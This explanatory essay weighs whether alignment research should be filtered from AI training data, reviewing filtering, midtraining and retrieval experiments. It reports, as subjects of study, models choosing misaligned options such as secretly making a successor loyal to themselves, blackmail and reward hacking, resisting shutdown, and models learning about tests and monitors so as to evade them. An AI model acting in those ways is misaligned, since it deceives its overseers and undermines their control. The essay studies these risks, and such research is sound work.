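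Smaller reports also describe uneven results. Tay gave eight academic search tools a question based on the title of a retracted paper from 2020, and only some flagged the retraction. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that 21 chatbots were unreliable at picking out the retracted papers from a list of 132 publications and gave different answers to the same prompt. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes a study in which GPT-4o mini assessed 217 retracted or low-quality papers and never mentioned a retraction or any other concern.

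Most of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and current agents may check more carefully. But even a better model can't discount a retracted paper if, as Chauhan points out, neither its context nor its training data mentions the retraction. The problem is worse in alignment research, because much of it appears in preprints and forum posts that no journal can retract. An author who finds a bug may mention it only in a comment, which a search index could easily leave out. It would be safer to put "Withdrawn" in the post's title, and the reason and a link to the corrected result in the first sentence.

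## Should alignment research be kept out of training and supplied only when needed?

Some people in AI safety have proposed leaving alignment research out of training data because they worry about what models might learn from it. Experiments so far give little support for removing the whole field. In small models, filtering out text about AI reduced harmful choices, but adding examples of well-behaved AI systems worked better. OpenAI, however, found no consistent benefit from such examples on more realistic tests. The case is stronger for withholding the much smaller set of documents that describe how developers test and monitor their models.

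### Filter, test, then specialise

Under the proposal, a developer removes alignment and machine-learning research from the pretraining data, trains a model on the rest and tests it for dangerous behaviour. If the model passes, the developer fine-tunes a copy on alignment research, under close monitoring, to create a specialised research model. The crudest filter would drop whole sources, such as the main alignment forums. A more precise one would use a language model to pick out sensitive documents, such as plans for testing models for deception.

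One reason for the proposal is that training a model on text about AI may affect how the model behaves. Much of this text describes AI systems that lie, resist shutdown or seize power, and a model told to act as an AI assistant might imitate them. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

The other reason is that the text may help a model deceive its developers. To do so reliably, a model would need to know that it is in training, what evaluators look for, and how a test differs from real use. Supporters of the proposal doubt that a model could work all of this out without reading about it. They also expect removing the text to reduce general ability only slightly, because alignment research is a tiny part of a training corpus.

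Developers can remove a topic from training data without ruining a model. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data of models at Anthropic. This lowered accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, and preserved useful abilities.

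### Models trained on different text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI affects how models trained on it behave. They compared 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. They left one model's data unchanged. For another, they used a keyword filter to remove any document that contained a term such as "RLHF", "OpenAI" or "HAL 9000", or that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with other documents from the corpus.

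Other models trained on additional synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their data. In these documents, AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved either well or badly.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios drawn from articles but not those drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option and its average score on seven tests of general ability.

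| Text about AI | Articles, before post-training | Textbooks, before post-training | Articles, after post-training | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% | 35% | 49% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 48% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 46% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 45% |
| Filtered, good examples added | 4% | 4% | 16% | 47% |

Good examples reduced misaligned choices much more than filtering did, and most of their benefit survived post-training. The benefit of filtering shrank from 14 percentage points to 4, although it was 10 when the prompt told the model it was an AI assistant. Once a model had good examples, filtering made little further difference after post-training.

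The evidence for filtering may be weaker than it looks. The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to favour one answer position regardless of content. Because the researchers tested every question with the answers in both orders, this tendency pulls the model's score towards 50%, the score expected from random guessing, and could account for part of the gap. The filter also removed news, fiction and general machine-learning text, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of removing only alignment research.

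Filtering lowered general ability by one point, and adding good examples throughout training lowered it by four. With the added examples, some scores fell further, such as from 85% to 74% on easy science questions. None of the seven tests focuses on machine learning or alignment, where removing the research would probably do the most damage.

Text added late in training had a larger immediate effect. When Tice and colleagues added 500 million tokens of good examples in the last 1% of training, the model chose misaligned options 1% of the time before post-training and 15% afterwards. With the same amount of bad examples, the figures were 74% and 46%, much worse than when the bad examples were spread throughout training.

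This could be a problem for the proposal, which saves documents about AI misbehaviour for the end. Research papers may do less harm than stories in which an AI system chooses to misbehave, but the experiment did not test adding research papers late.

The proposal also relies on a test taken before the final round of training, which may be reasonable in some cases. After further fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice questions, the models in the Tice study behaved about as well as before. But fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice made all four main models broadly misaligned, including the one trained on good examples. A developer would therefore have to test the specialised model again, and by then it would have been trained on material about the tests.

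### Larger models and more realistic tests

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy trained on about 340 million tokens of good examples, another on the same amount of bad examples, and a third on neither. All three then trained on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks. The researchers left out safety training so it would not obscure the effect of the documents.

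On the scenarios from the Tice study, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On seven chat tests, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad examples mostly scored about the same. The first did better on a blackmail test, and the second did better on a test of concern for human well-being. The three copies' average scores did not differ significantly on the agentic tests, which included impossible programming tasks that tempt a model to cheat.

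Both kinds of document seemed to help somewhat in chat, where the two copies trained on them did at least as well as the third on every test. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment, whether the examples are good or bad, may make the subject more salient to a model. If so, removing alignment research from the training data could make a model's behaviour slightly worse.

The study used only one type of document, added it only in midtraining, and may not have added enough. The researchers also did not check whether the documents helped models recognise that they were being tested, which could make the models look better behaved than they are. Since the researchers never removed any text, their results are only indirect evidence about filtering.

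In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) show how easily later training can override what a model learned from documents. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about a charter for sharing out the work fairly. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. In later assignments where the charter's choice was not the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

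The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour a cheaper crew over the charter's choice. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, but in conversation it recalled and endorsed the charter about as much as before.

Most conditions had only one training run, and the world was fictional. Baines and colleagues also cite more encouraging work at Anthropic, in which training on documents about Claude's constitution improved behaviour on unfamiliar agentic tests, and the improvement could persist through reinforcement learning. Still, if a few examples can override millions of tokens of documents, alignment papers in a pretraining corpus probably have limited influence on a finished model's behaviour.

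### Replies to the proposal

One of the Tice study's researchers wrote in an online discussion that the team does not expect to recommend filtering. The researcher's main concern was that filtering would leave models with a much weaker understanding of AI, which could harm automated alignment research and the advice models give to policymakers and the public. Adding good examples had also worked better than filtering.

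Another commenter argued that filtering could backfire if a model learns to exploit flaws in its scoring (reward hacking) during reinforcement learning. A model that has read about reward hacking may recognise it as a known fault with a limited meaning, whereas one that hasn't may draw a broader lesson about what kind of system it is and be less able to correct itself. The experiments with harmful advice don't settle this, because no model in them was consistently more resistant than the others and none of the advice concerned reward hacking.

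Some researchers think it is usually good for alignment work to enter training data, because it makes models better at alignment research relative to other AI research. Supporters of filtering reply that only the specialised model needs this benefit, and that fine-tuning can provide it.

It is unclear how well late fine-tuning would make up for the missing years of literature. In experiments with models of the same size as those in the Tice study, researchers filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models still resisted learning the filtered material. That was the aim for biological threats, but it would be a serious drawback for an automated alignment researcher. A developer could probably do better by rewriting the literature in varied ways, which helps models learn small collections.

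The specialised model may also need more than alignment papers. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) found that models learned more from new documents when the training data also covered the background those documents assumed. On questions that required inference, this background material helped more than loosely related context did, but it was not consistently better than the same number of tokens of paraphrases. If the filter had also removed machine learning material, the developer might have to restore the textbooks along with the papers about method M.

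A further reply is that the choice makes little difference, because a system capable of taking over the world could work out the ideas in alignment papers by itself, and a small amount of text would not change strong motives. One answer is that the text may matter earlier, when a model is capable enough to interfere with its training but still makes mistakes about how to do so.

The Tice study is only weak evidence against the small-lever view. About 1% of the training data changed the models' answers a great deal, but that 1% was 5.5 billion tokens, and many of the documents were written for the test scenarios. Alignment researchers have probably written far less than that.

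### Why filtering may suit knowledge better than conduct

In the trading experiment, later examples changed the model's behavior but not what it had learned about the charter. A developer may therefore be able to train away bad behavior that a model picked up from reading about AI, without removing what it learned about how evaluators test for that behavior. If so, the case for filtering depends more on what models learn about tests than on how they learn to behave.

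The researchers who filtered text about biological threats similarly think filtering works well for precise knowledge found in a few documents, and less well for general tendencies such as toxicity. The details of a particular monitoring system are such precise knowledge. Tice and colleagues also think filtering may still be worthwhile for this material, for example detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

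The argument is plausible, but neither the Tice study nor OpenAI's tested its main promised benefit, which is that models that have read less about tests would be worse at recognising or evading them.

### What an agent with only a library would lose

A middle position is to leave alignment research out of the weights permanently and let research agents retrieve it. The developer would need just one model. Only the copies assigned to alignment work would have access to a library of papers and logs. The operator could record what each agent opened, correct an entry, or withdraw access.

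Keeping alignment research out of training would protect less than it seems to. Most alignment papers are public, so any agent with ordinary web access could find them unless its search tool blocked them. An agent researching how to monitor models would also have monitoring methods in its context while someone was monitoring it. Retrieval would still limit how much the agent knew at one time, and a log would record what it had read.

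The most obvious drawback is that an agent planning an experiment on B could not recall, unprompted, that M had failed there. The experiments on biological threats measured a comparable loss. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had no documents and had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. They did well on multiple-choice questions about a paper when the prompt included its abstract, but the researchers had designed those questions to be trivial for anyone with the abstract. The result therefore shows only that a filtered model can read an answer from the abstract.

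Developers also don't need to leave a research record out of training for an agent to benefit from retrieving it. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch, then let them retrieve either new web text or text from their own training data. Among the larger models, retrieving training text gave 72% to 92% of the benefit of retrieving new text.

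Singh and colleagues also found that larger models with more pretraining gained more accuracy from retrieved passages on multiple-choice tests. This suggests that what a model has already learned helps it use retrieved text. But the experiment varied the amount of general training, so it can't show how much an agent needs to know about a particular field.

Fluency with a field's concepts is harder to replace with a document. The closest test, described in *Introducing talkie*, used language models with a much larger gap in their knowledge than a model that lacks only alignment research. They were trained only on text from before 1931, which contained nothing about digital computers. The researchers gave these models a few Python functions as examples in context, then asked them to solve programming problems. They compared the results with those of models of the same design trained on the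 modern web, giving every model 100 attempts at each problem.

The older text was enough for a few successes. Given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, one model wrote a decoding function that shifted them back. But *Talkie*, an article about the project, reports that the vintage model did far worse than the modern ones.

Removing alignment research would leave a much smaller gap. A model that understands statistics, programming and machine learning could probably learn what "sycophancy" means from a definition and a few examples. If the developer removed machine learning too, the agent would be more like the 1930 model. It might be able to adapt a training script without understanding why the script worked.

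The Tice study hints at such a loss. On a personality test that addressed the models as AI systems, the filtered model's answers were closer to random than the others'. The researchers think that model poorly understood how an AI system should behave.

The experiments described here do not measure how filtering affects an agent's ability to decide what to search for. The effect could be large, since agents draw on trained knowledge when they write queries. An agent that had never encountered the word "sycophancy" might search for "model agrees with users too often" and miss papers that use the technical term. An agent that had never read about reward hacking might not suspect that a model was doing it, and so never search for the subject.

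A survey or browsable list would help, but a person or model that knows the field well enough would have to prepare it. In one run, the August agents did almost as well on sycophancy without a survey or the internet, probably because they already knew so much about it. A filtered model would have little such knowledge to use if its library failed.

An agent that wasn't trained on alignment research might try a wider range of methods, because it would have no trained preference for the dominant ones. But it could just as easily adopt whatever its survey listed first.

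### Withholding only the details of tests

A developer could avoid most of these losses by training on ordinary alignment research, including failed experiments, and leaving out only documents that would help a model pass a test dishonestly. The excluded documents might include the exact questions in an evaluation, the instructions given to a monitor, or a list of behaviours that the monitor misses. The original proposal has a similar category for information too sensitive to share even with a specialised research model. Agents that needed the less sensitive excluded documents could retrieve them from a restricted library.

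Authors can already ask developers to leave a document out of training by adding a canary string, a distinctive sequence of characters. This works only if developers filter for the string and nobody copies the text without it. If a laboratory plans to reuse an evaluation, the safest course is to publish the method and results but keep the questions private.
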